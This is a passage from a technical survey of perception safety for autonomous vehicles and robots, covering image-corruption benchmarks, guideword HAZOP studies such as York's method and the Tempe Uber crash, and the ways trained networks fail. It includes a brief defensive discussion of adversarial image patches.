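Most of these losses are small compared with those of the 2019 detectors. This does not prove that the models interpret blurred images well, because a planner can often continue sensibly using the car's speed and the navigation command. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on another benchmark, nuScenes, in which planners performed almost as well with their cameras blanked out.

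Their own model, DriveBase+, had the highest scores, 91.27 on clean images and 90.78 on average under corruption. Its training included blurred and darkened images, which covered two of the five corruptions tested. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, this kind of training reduced the average drop in score on those two from 2.20 points to 0.38. Almost all of the improvement on the other corruptions was on motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training. These narrow gains are a reason to test with more kinds of corruption. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) provides ten more for ImageNet, including checkerboards and sparkles.

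Failures can be even harder to detect in a model that answers questions about traffic. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on clean images, on images with 15 types of corruption, and with no image. The test without an image works like a negative test case, since the correct response is to report that nothing is visible. The models often give plausible answers without any visual basis. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) gives one reason. In a set of questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" is the correct answer about 78.6 percent of the time, so a model that always gives this answer would score the same in fog as in clear weather.

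*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a report on a 2025 competition, found that the five winning teams on driving questions differed most clearly in their robustness to corruption.

Other benchmarks corrupt several sensors together. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applies 16 corruptions, including sensor failures as well as weather, to systems that combine cameras with lidar (a laser scanner). *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests map-building systems with 13 corruptions, nine of which affect both sensors. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tests systems with one sensor missing, and they did far better with lidar alone than with the camera alone. It also tests sensors that are misaligned or out of sync. These faults lie in the relation between sensors, as do the stereo checklist's entries for two cameras that deliver mismatched images.

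Some new benchmarks use recordings of real bad weather. AWDB has videos of winter driving, and ObsDriveBench has camera, lidar and radar recordings from fog, rain, snow and low light. According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), current robustness benchmarks still focus on how far performance falls and rarely check whether the model's confidence falls too.

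## Guideword studies of perception in vehicles and robots

CV-HAZOP and the corruption benchmarks both start from what can spoil an image. A hazard analysis can instead start from the perception software's output, its description of the surroundings, and examine how that description could be wrong. A missed pedestrian is then a single deviation, whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens or a gap in the training data. The resulting list of deviations is shorter and more directly related to what the car does next, but it helps less in choosing test images.

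Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, developed a method of this kind at the University of York. Engineers already had ways to find the hazards of a whole vehicle and guidance on checking a trained network against its safety requirements, but Molloy and McDermid knew of no established method for working out those requirements for perception.

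### The hazardous internal system state

The method divides an autonomous system into four parts: sense, understand, decide and act. The first two produce a world model, which is the system's current record of the road, the objects on it and the state of the vehicle itself. The decision software has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the vehicle may hit her even if the decision algorithm has no faults.

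In Molloy and McDermid's terms, a hazardous internal system state arises when the system's model of its environment, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is necessary because every world model is slightly inaccurate and out of date. If sensing and processing take a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres before the model is ready.

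How large a difference must be to count depends on what the vehicle is doing. The York method leaves that decision to the analysts and sets no numerical limits, unlike the error patterns of Salay and colleagues.

It also assumes that engineers have already listed the hazards of the vehicle as a whole, such as leaving the lane or braking when nothing is ahead. The guidewords then help engineers find the perception errors that could cause those hazards.

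### Ten guidewords for a world model

Molloy and McDermid started from 11 standard guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared about what the world model contains rather than the order in which the system identified it. They added "intermittent" for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again. The examples in the table come from their cases and worked tables.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
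|---|---|---|
| No / not | Misses a relevant part of the scene | Misses pedestrians behind trees at a crossing |
| More | Reports several things that are not there | An aircraft taxiing system reports joins in the concrete as painted lines |
| Less | Misses several things | Reports fewer lane markings than the road has |
| As well as | Reports one thing that is not there | Reports a cloud as a crossing truck |
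| Part of | Misses something that is there | Recognises only part of the road as drivable |
| Other than / instead | Gives the wrong class | Reports the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign | Reports that a pedestrian is approaching when she is moving away |
| Early | Identifies something sooner than safety requires | May cause an unnecessary response |
| Late | Identifies something too late for safe behaviour | The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona |
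| Intermittent | Finds something in some images only, or keeps changing its class | The same crash |

The cloud and the moon appeared on the displays of Tesla cars. The cloud is an example of pareidolia, in which a network finds a familiar object in a meaningless pattern. Molloy and McDermid consider it unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on, but that is reasonable only if the car does not brake before then.

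The moon is more worrying. On a straight road it stays in the same direction however far the car drives, so the false traffic light could last much longer than the false truck. The car might slow down for it, depending on how far away the light seems to be. A driver behind would see no reason to slow down and could hit the car from behind.

Several of the guidewords overlap. "No" and "part of" have almost the same definition, and "more" differs from "as well as" only in the number of false objects. Molloy and McDermid accept that experience might reduce the five guidewords for missing and extra things to "false positive" and "false negative". Their own tables give a reason not to go that far, since a system that misses the whole road has to stop, whereas one that misses half of it may carry on in the wrong lane.

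### "Late" and "intermittent" in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise. Molloy and McDermid use the crash as their example of the guideword "late", saying that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

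The official investigation does not support that detail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle and predicted for the first time that she would be fully in the vehicle's path. The system therefore detected her early enough but was late to recognize that a collision was coming.

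| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later ones) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
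| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changes of class caused the delay. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object of class "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly stopped using the positions that would have shown this.

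The car's braking limits can be used to estimate what "late" meant in this case. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. From 20 metres per second, the car would travel about 26 metres in that time and slow to about 15 metres per second. It would then need another 15² / (2 × 7), or 16 metres, to stop, for a total of 42 metres. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 42 metres from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the collision. Any recognition after that was too late for the car to stop within these limits, although harder braking or a change of direction might still have helped.

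Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one more second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. A safeguard against "as well as" had therefore made "late" worse. A team that records a safeguard in a HAZOP table should reapply the guidewords with the safeguard in place.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes. It also let the car brake up to its limits even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. An analyst who applied the guideword "intermittent" to an object's class might have asked for the first change.

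Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords partly by studying reported failures of perception, so we would expect the guidewords to fit the reports. The crash is therefore not evidence that the method would have predicted the failure. A fair test would apply the guidewords to a system whose failures the analysts do not yet know.

### From a driving scenario to a table

A world model can be wrong in so many ways that analysts need to consider a specific situation. The York method describes each situation with a nine-element template from Guiochet's work on robots. Molloy and McDermid filled in this template for a camera that keeps a car in the centre of its lane.

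| Element | Lane centring |
|---|---|
| Primary environment | Motorway, A road or urban street |
| Goal | Detect the lane and keep the car in its centre |
| Scope | No restriction recorded |
| Pre-conditions | The car is on a recognised road with lane lines |
| Success end condition | Speed and steering keep the car safely in the centre |
| Failed end condition | The car leaves the lane or the carriageway |
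| Actors | The car's control system |
| Trigger | The car drives along a recognised road with lane lines |
| Description | Detect the road, then send speed and steering commands. If detection fails, tell the driver |

Limits such as the weather in which the function has to work belong in the scope. Leaving them out makes the analysis less useful, because a lane marking missed in heavy snow calls for a different response from one missed in sunshine.

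The results go into a table with nine columns: function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. The main addition to the chemical plant example is the situation, which here means the type of road. If the system reports something else as drivable "as well as" the road, the car may drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway or onto the pavement in a town.

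A derived safety requirement is a demand on the design that makes a cause less likely or its consequences less severe. For perception, it might require a second sensor, different training data, a change to the network, or a larger training penalty for missing a pedestrian than for missing a litter bin.

For lane centring, the parameters are the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, the car's heading, the lane's current curvature and the predicted curvature ahead. Six parameters and ten guidewords give 60 combinations, of which the published tables cover 26.

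### A lane-centring entry in numbers

One of the 26 entries applies "less" to the current curvature of the lane:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | The system reports less curvature than the lane has |
| Hazard | The car steers too little for the curve |
| Consequence on a motorway | It may drift across other lanes |
| Consequence on an A road or in a town | It may enter the oncoming lane or leave the road, with a possible collision |
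| Causes | Faulty camera, misinterpreted data, a value out of range, or a conflict between the camera and internal data |
| Derived safety requirement | None published |

The entry gives no sizes, but an illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly such an error becomes dangerous. A car that follows a curve of radius r at speed v accelerates sideways at

a = v² / r

Suppose the car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a curve with a radius of 250 metres. It needs a sideways acceleration of 625 / 250 = 2.5 m/s². If the system perceives a radius of 400 metres, the car steers for only 625 / 400, or about 1.6 m/s². The shortfall is about 0.94 m/s², and after t seconds the car is too far towards the outside of the curve by

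y = ½ × 0.94 × t²

After two seconds this is about 1.9 metres. A car 1.85 metres wide has only 90 centimetres on each side in a lane 3.65 metres wide, so it would cross the line after about 1.4 seconds.

The same formula gives the missing requirement. To keep the car within its 90 centimetres for two seconds, the shortfall must not exceed 2 × 0.9 / 2² = 0.45 m/s². Dividing by v² gives the largest acceptable error in curvature, 0.45 / 625 or about 0.0007 per metre. The true curvature is 1/250 or 0.004 per metre, so the system may underestimate it by up to 18 percent, which means it may report a radius of up to about 305 metres. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. Engineers can test this requirement because it sets a measurable limit, which "may drift across other lanes" does not.

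The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the steering in the meantime. A real system would also measure its position in the lane and detect the drift. But in the York example both measurements come from the same camera, so glare or worn markings could spoil both at once. Examining one parameter at a time does not reveal this. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that such common causes may be frequent and leave them for later work.

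A separate entry covers the predicted curvature of the road ahead, which the car uses to choose its speed. The paper takes a normal limit of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration from the UN's steering regulation. At 30 metres per second, a predicted radius of 400 metres gives a sideways acceleration of 2.25 m/s², which is within the limit, so the car does not slow down. If the radius is really 250 metres, following the curve requires 3.6 m/s², and the car has entered it too fast. The safe speed would have been about 27 metres per second.

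### Errors in the radar tables

To show that the method is not limited to cameras, Molloy and McDermid also applied it to radar in three functions: adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning. The parameters are the distance and relative velocity of the vehicle ahead, and the car's own velocity and acceleration. Each is combined with the guidewords "more", "less", "not", "intermittent" and "reverse". The analysis lists 68 deviations. Sixty are the same 20 measurement errors repeated for each function, and the rest concern the brake command and the warning itself.

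The most useful radar entry is probably "reverse" applied to distance. A negative distance to the vehicle ahead would place it behind or inside the car. Since this is impossible, a simple check can reject the value and flag an error. A HAZOP can be worthwhile even for a check this obvious, since Molloy and McDermid had earlier analysed a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

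Other entries contradict each other. The emergency braking table lists early braking as the effect of reporting "more" than the true distance, but a later table for the same function lists this error as a cause of late braking. The later table is correct. Suppose a car closes on an obstacle at 15 metres per second and brakes when the reported distance falls to 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds before impact. If the radar overstates distances by 20 percent, the car brakes when the obstacle is really 18.75 metres away, 1.25 seconds before impact. The tables for collision warning contain the same contradiction, while the one for cruise control is correct. A requirement based on the wrong row would guard against unnecessary braking but not against late braking, which is more dangerous.

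Molloy and McDermid's published tables also don't apply "late" to anything the sensors report, so they have no row for what happened in the Tempe crash. In these tables, "late" applies only to the brake command and the collision warning. The tables list four wrong measurements as causes of late braking but omit late recognition of the obstacle, and the radar tables have no parameter for an object's class.

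The listed causes are the same general ones as for the camera, such as a faulty unit or misinterpreted data. They omit effects specific to radar, such as a signal that bounces off a guardrail and creates a false target. The radar example therefore shows that the table format works for other sensors, but not that it helps analysts find hazards specific to those sensors.

Lidar comes up mainly as a possible remedy. Rain and fog scatter some of a lidar's light back to the sensor and change the pattern of noise. A system that monitors this noise could detect that the weather is impairing its sensors and slow down. This kind of self-check is at issue in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla.

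### Limits and later work at York

Molloy and McDermid describe their analysis as partial. It does not include lane departure warning, which they had planned to add in an appendix, and the tables omit the column for derived safety requirements. The text describes a few of these requirements, such as the check for impossible values, but a reader cannot trace an entry from its guideword to a design change.

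The analysis also treats each sensor alone. Most automated vehicles combine several, and a deviation in one may be harmless if another corrects it. Molloy and McDermid defend their choice by arguing that sensors fail in different ways, so engineers need to know each one's weaknesses before deciding what another should compensate for. Combining sensors can also introduce new failures. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, but the software that merged their results lost her tracking history.

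They recommend applying the method after engineers have chosen the sensors and the kind of network, but their own example describes only general functions, which partly explains why so many entries have the same causes. The example also lacks a column for operating modes, which they consider necessary because an error in the estimated speed of the car ahead has different effects when the vehicle is pulling away than when it is cruising.

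They did not compare the method with another one, or with engineers working without guidewords. They expect the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway, and reply that such problems keep appearing in vehicles on the road. That is a good reason to search systematically, but it does not show that this method finds more problems than the alternatives.

A trial was supposed to provide some of the missing evidence. When the paper was written, Molloy and McDermid were applying the method to a small robot for deliveries inside a university building. The University of York's *Working in harmony with robots* describes a plan to start with one delivery robot when the university's Institute for Safe Autonomy opened in early 2022. This may be the same robot. York does not appear to have published results from the trial.

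York's wider guidance does include the method. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to link SACE, which covers the safety of the whole system, with AMLAS, which covers the learned components. For example, SACE might establish that a car must not leave its lane. The perception HAZOP would turn this into limits on errors, such as errors in curvature, and AMLAS would be used to gather evidence that the network stays within those limits. A parallel analysis covers decisions that would be dangerous even with a perfect world model. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues published version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026.

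In a presentation for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) lists "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" as guidewords for AI systems in general. "Misinterpretation" is close to York's "other than". The York tables don't cover "overconfidence" because none of their parameters is the system's confidence in its own output, but a team could reach the same deviation by adding that parameter and applying "more" to it. "Drift" suggests a gradual change over months, which a team could easily overlook when analysing a scenario that lasts a few seconds.

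### Three studies of other machines

Guideword studies of other machines have examined perception as one part of a larger system. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) analyses a driverless truck that shields road workers. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) share several authors, and both concern the camera of an underwater vehicle.

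| | Bagschik and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidewords for perception | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small | Standard words plus wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed, incapable | Too late, wrong value, no value |
| Team | Experts, number not stated | Not described | Not described |
| Published results | 37 malfunctions of 16 functions, not all of them perception | 27 rows, several with the same hazard | One complete row |
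| Effect on the design | None reported | Safeguards proposed | Safeguards proposed, retrained detectors compared |

### A driverless truck for roadworks

The protective vehicle follows a lead vehicle along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at up to 10 km/h. Bagschik and colleagues adapted a railway version of HAZOP to analyse it. They first drew a graph of all the skills the vehicle needs, such as perceiving objects or following a lane, and how these depend on each other. They then combined each skill's parameters with guidewords chosen for that type of skill. The parameters for perceiving objects include relative position, size and speed. Applying "too small" to size, for example, gives a failure in which the vehicle perceives an obstacle as smaller than it is.

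Their main addition was to combine every malfunction automatically with a set of scenes, each specifying details such as the lane markings, what stands on the hard shoulder, the weather and the vehicle's speed. A database then removed pointless combinations, such as failing to recognise an object in a scene without objects.

Perception matters most in the normal driving mode, in which the vehicle keeps about 100 metres behind the lead vehicle. The database generated 5,328 events for this mode and kept 377, of which experts judged 170 hazardous. These figures also cover planning and control, so they do not show how many of the hazards come from perception. In one hazardous event, the vehicle drives at 10 km/h towards a person or an animal on the hard shoulder, and its software does not treat the object as relevant.

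One of the filters is a poor fit for perception. Following the practice of ISO 26262, Bagschik and colleagues allowed only one thing to go wrong at a time, and they counted weather outside the specification as one. The filter therefore removed any event in which the vehicle misses an object in such weather. Fog is an obvious reason for a camera to miss an object, so the rule counts a cause and its effect as two separate problems. It makes more sense for independent faults, such as two broken wires.

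### An underwater vehicle at three levels

The underwater vehicle uses a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detection network, to find a dock and steer into it. Qi and colleagues argue that one table cannot cover both the vehicle and the inside of its network, so they carry out a HAZOP at three levels.

The system level covers the vehicle's parts and the flow of data between them. With the guideword "no", the camera sends nothing to the detector, and the vehicle may drift off course because it does not counteract the current. The proposed safeguards include acoustic guidance, a route planned in advance and a greater distance from obstacles whenever the system is uncertain. For a permanent loss of images, the proposed safeguard is a monitor that checks for blank images.

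Misclassification is another cause of a wrong course, but the system-level analysis does not explain why the detector misclassifies. The next level therefore covers how developers made the detector, including data collection, labelling and settings. Applying the guideword "wrong" to labelling identifies low accuracy caused by a person mislabelling the training images. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because a wrong label can cause harm only once the trained detector is steering a vehicle.

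The third level covers the layers of the network, and its entries are much less specific to the vehicle. One entry lists too few layers as a possible cause of imprecise feature extraction and recommends adding more, which could apply to almost any network. It does not specify how many layers would be enough or how the error would appear during docking.

The three tables are useful together only if analysts can connect them. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guideword at different levels, so that "no action" by the vehicle might be linked to "no localisation" by the software. They admit this works only if the analysts happened to use matching words. As an alternative, they sketch a network of probabilities that connects causes and safeguards across levels, but its numbers are only illustrative.

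### From a guideword to a failure probability

One safeguard in the underwater study is a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, which Qi and colleagues write as "X". Dong and colleagues developed a way to estimate the classifier's reliability and work out how reliable it needs to be. Their example is a similar vehicle that inspects underwater equipment, such as pipelines, and then docks.

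The analysis starts from the data that the object detector sends to the software for avoiding obstacles and planning a path. For the guideword "wrong value", the cause is a misclassification. The vehicle may then navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment it is meant to inspect, hit it or fail to inspect it. This chain of events becomes one branch of a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance as the top event. Once engineers set an acceptable probability for the top event, they can use the tree to work out how often each component can be allowed to fail.

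For the classifier, Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets image x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how likely the vehicle is to encounter that image. λ is the error rate weighted by actual use. Suppose 80 percent of the images come from clear water, where the classifier gets 1 percent wrong, and 20 percent from murky water, where it gets 10 percent wrong. Then λ is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 2.8 percent. A test set with equal numbers of clear and murky images would give 5.5 percent.

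If acoustic guidance corrects the vehicle in 99 of 100 such cases, independently of the camera, the probability that an error goes uncorrected falls to 0.028 percent. Engineers would have to justify the assumption of independence. These numbers are invented because Dong and colleagues set no target for their vehicle. They suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but note that such records may be lacking.

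They tested the detector in a simulated tank with six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated λ. When they repeated the comparison on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

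The estimate covers only object classification. Dong and colleagues leave the detector's other functions, including locating objects, tracking them and detecting them in time, for future work. Their HAZOP table does list "too late" for the detector's output, but the published row has no causes, consequences or safeguards. Their reliability figure also ignores timing, so a correct classification counts as a success even if it arrives too late for the vehicle to avoid hitting the pipe.

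## Optical hazards and failures of the learned model

In a guideword study of a car's world model, a missing pedestrian is one deviation whatever the cause, but an engineer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. Dense fog may have hidden the pedestrian from the camera, in which case more training will not make her visible. Or the network may have missed her even though the image shows her clearly. CV-HAZOP follows light from its source to the sensor, so it is well suited to finding causes like fog. It is less clear that its list of hazards also covers the failures of a trained network.

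### Is the information still in the image?

An optical hazard removes information from the image, while a learned failure occurs even though the image contains the information the model needs. To tell them apart when a model misses a pedestrian, testers can show the same image to other observers, such as a person or a second network. If one of them reliably finds the pedestrian, the image must contain enough information to find her.

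The test works in only one direction, because the information may still be present even if every observer fails. For example, pretrained stereo networks typically fail on blank, shiny surfaces, but a method that uses a lamp's reflection can still estimate the distance.

A model's error rate therefore has two parts:

E_model = E_best + (E_model − E_best)

E_best is the lowest error rate that any observer could achieve with these images, and the part in brackets is the learned failure. Nobody can calculate E_best for street scenes, but it cannot be higher than the error rate of an actual observer. If a detector misses the pedestrian in 40 of 100 foggy images and people miss her in 10, at least 30 of the detector's misses are learned failures.

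*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases reliability requirements on a comparison with human vision. It uses CV-HAZOP to choose which changes to an image matter for safety. For each change, such as added blur, an analyst identifies the location, parameter and guideword. The study first removed the catalogue entries that do not concern images and ended up with 31 changes whose strength can vary continuously. It tried eight of them.

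People are an imperfect reference because they also use what they know about streets. For example, someone who sees two shoes under a parked van infers that a person is behind it.

An optical hazard can cause a failure of the learned model. Michaelis and colleagues show that when software adds snow to an image, Faster R-CNN fails to recognise objects that people can still see clearly. The catalogue lists snow under the medium, but by the test above the detector's error is a failure of the learned model.

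### Learning in the CV-HAZOP catalogue

In the annotated *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, 193 of the 1,470 rows concern the algorithm. Most of these cover settings, stored images from earlier, calibration, timing or the computer that runs the software. Only 52 rows, under the parameter "models", cover what the algorithm has learned or assumes about the world.

The table compares six common failures of learned systems with the nearest entries in the catalogue and with WildDash.

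| Failure | Nearest catalogue entry | In WildDash |
|---|---|---|
| Rare object types | The trained model covers too few variants of a task (ID 1353) | "Variations" cluster |
| Reliance on background | None under the algorithm | Upside-down and rearranged scenes |
| Distribution shift | The light has moved since training (ID 30) | Scenes from many countries |
| Overconfidence | Wrong probabilities give wrong confidences (ID 1363) | Negative tests |
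| Adversarial inputs | None under the algorithm | None |
| Objects seen in noise or clouds | The algorithm confuses noise with signal (ID 1344) | Negative tests with noise and clouds |

The entries on learning are hard to use in an audit. An analyst can see fog in a test image, but ID 1353 depends on the training data, which the image does not show. None of the 117 entries in the 2017 stereo checklist come from the algorithm location, so a dataset could reach full hazard coverage on that checklist without testing for any algorithm hazards.

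### How networks fail on clear images

**Rare object types.** Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, so an object that appears in one in 10,000 images has little influence on the result. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Many datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. If other software then predicts a walking pace, the car may misjudge where the rider will be.

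WildDash's "variations" cluster covers unusual examples of known classes. Severe variations lowered the scores of the three panoptic entries on the WildDash leaderboard by 12 to 18 percent, compared with 33 to 39 percent for an obstructed windscreen. The figures for variations are very uncertain because only about one image in 200 contains severe variations.

The cluster also misses objects that belong to no road class, such as cows. WD-Pascal, a small dataset from 2019, partly fills this gap by pasting animals into WildDash scenes. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the results often look unrealistic, partly because some animals are incomplete. A network might therefore learn to detect signs of the pasting instead of the animal itself.

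*COOOL* (2024) instead uses real dashcam videos of rare or novel hazards. More than 10,000 of its annotations mark hazards smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. If a system misses one of these, the cause could be optical (the object covers few pixels), learned (the object is unfamiliar) or both.

**Reliance on background.** A network learns to use whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data, including an object's surroundings. Abrecht and colleagues cite an example in which placing a guitar over part of a picture of a monkey, with no other change, makes the network detect a person.

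To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the animal's appearance favours "monkey" over "person" by 10 to 1, but guitars appear with people 100 times as often as with monkeys in the training images. If the network multiplies these odds, "person" wins by 10 to 1.

In road scenes, position in the image can have the same effect. For example, an upside-down street in WildDash made a network's predictions vary between road and sky. Language models that answer questions about traffic can instead rely on patterns in the data, such as how often "going straight" is the correct answer.

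**Distribution shift.** Training fits a network to one set of images and does little to constrain its behaviour on others. Abrecht and colleagues separate changes in the world over time, such as new fashions and vehicles, from differences in how people collect images, such as a different camera or synthetic data. In the 2018 WildDash experiment, a network trained on Cityscapes lost about three quarters of its score under such a shift, and the hazards in the images caused only part of the loss.

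**Overconfidence.** A classifier calculates a score z for each class and usually converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The confidences add up to 1, so the network has to divide its confidence among the classes it knows, even if the object belongs to none of them. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67 percent. Multiplying all three scores by five raises that to more than 99 percent. In common types of network, the scores can grow as an input moves further from the training data, so a very strange object may receive a very high confidence.

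Abrecht and colleagues warn that networks are typically poorly calibrated, meaning that detections with 90 percent confidence are not correct 90 percent of the time. Engineers can adjust the confidences, but the adjustment becomes less reliable on unfamiliar data. This weakens the method of rejecting pixels with a low maximum confidence, which the WildDash website suggests and *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) also describes. Such a threshold would catch some errors, but not those with high confidence.

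**Adversarial inputs.** An attacker can alter an image or an object on purpose to cause an error. Ordinary noise raises a network's score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up. If the score is simply a weighted sum of n pixel values, and all the weights have size w, changing every pixel by one grey level shifts the score by

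n × w for an attacker, and typically √n × w for random noise

An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, so the attacker's effect is √307,200, or about 554, times as large as that of random noise. A person would hardly notice either change. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows why a test with random noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

An attacker could use a printed patch to fool a car's detector. In Abrecht and colleagues' example, the detector misses a stop sign, and the car may not stop. Training on deliberately disturbed images is one defence, but it can lower performance on ordinary images, as it did for the wheeled robot in the study by Dong and colleagues.

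A guideword analysis can include attackers if the team looks for them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) applies the guideword "no action" to the data flow from a vehicle's camera and lists lens tampering and hardware failure as causes. The hazard is an unnecessary emergency stop, and the recommendations include checking that the camera is working and that its image quality is adequate. These checks might detect a covered lens, but they would probably miss a patch on a stop sign because the image would still be sharp.

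**Objects in noise and clouds.** A network that must choose among known classes may pick one because a meaningless pattern has a similar texture. This could explain pareidolia such as the truck that a Tesla falsely detected in a cloud. Zendel and colleagues found that noise and fine texture strongly influenced the labels that networks assigned in WildDash's abstract negative tests, favouring classes that look similar.

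The 15 negative tests consist of five altered street scenes, five abstract or noisy images and five unrelated subjects, including a sky with only clouds. The best network in 2018 scored 27.4 percent on them, and that score combines optical failures with failures of the learned model. An error on pure noise has an optical cause because the image contains no information about a street. Reporting a truck in a sharp photograph of clouds is a failure of the learned model, since the photograph contains everything needed to recognise clouds.

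### Fourteen safety concerns for driving perception

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list what can make a network unsafe even when all the equipment works. They call each item a safety concern and define it as a source of a functional insufficiency, ISO 21448's term for a weakness in a system without faults.

A network's training data may lack a certain type of stop sign. This gap is the safety concern, and encountering such a sign is the triggering condition. The network may then mislabel the sign, and the car may drive on. If the wrong label is for another sign that also requires stopping, no hazard follows.

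The table shows the 14 concerns in their four groups. The last column is a new comparison with the catalogue, and most of the matches are only partial.

| Group | Safety concern | Example | Nearest CV-HAZOP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited ability to specify the operational design domain | Nobody can describe every texture at a junction | None |
| | Insufficient coverage of that domain | Few images of rare objects | Algorithm (ID 1353) |
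| | Distribution shift over time | Ageing sensors, new vehicles | Electronics (ID 1238), ageing only |
| Data | Leakage | Nearly identical images in the training and test sets | None |
| | Poor labels | Wrong classes in the training data | Algorithm (ID 1365) |
| | Data biases | Few wheelchair users | Algorithm (ID 1352) |
| | Domain mismatch | Training images from a different camera | Algorithm (ID 1339) |
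| Network | Side effects of design choices | Equal penalties for unequally dangerous errors | Algorithm (ID 1357) |
| | Unreliable uncertainty estimates | High confidence in a wrong label | Algorithm (ID 1363) |
| | Brittleness | A small change in the image changes the label | Algorithm (ID 1343) |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot tell why the network failed | None |
| Evaluation | Mismatch of intention, specification and result | Equally good networks fail in different ways | Algorithm (ID 1356) |
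| | Scores that ignore safety | Near and distant objects count equally | None |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases | The test set contains no such case | Algorithm (ID 1378) |

Nine of the ten nearest matches are under the algorithm, and the other is under the camera's electronics. The catalogue's five other locations, from light sources to the lens, have none. Entries at those locations mostly describe triggering conditions, such as glare, whereas the safety concerns describe weaknesses that such conditions activate, such as a lack of glare in the training data.

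The two lists are therefore more useful together. The original list of nine concerns, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), already recommended CV-HAZOP for choosing test cases. The catalogue cannot replace the concerns about evaluation, because it covers the vision system and not the methods for testing it. For example, reusing training images in the test set gives a misleading score however many hazards the images contain.

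### Optics or training data?

One view is that optical hazards are still the right basis for testing learned systems. In a talk about the catalogue and WildDash, Zendel argued that test data for deep learning and classical algorithms needs comparable scrutiny. The 2018 WildDash paper gives another reason, which is that engineers often cannot trace a network's error to its cause. If the network repeatedly fails on images labelled with glare, however, they have a possible cause to investigate. They can do this without understanding the network's inner workings, and can use the same images to test its successor.

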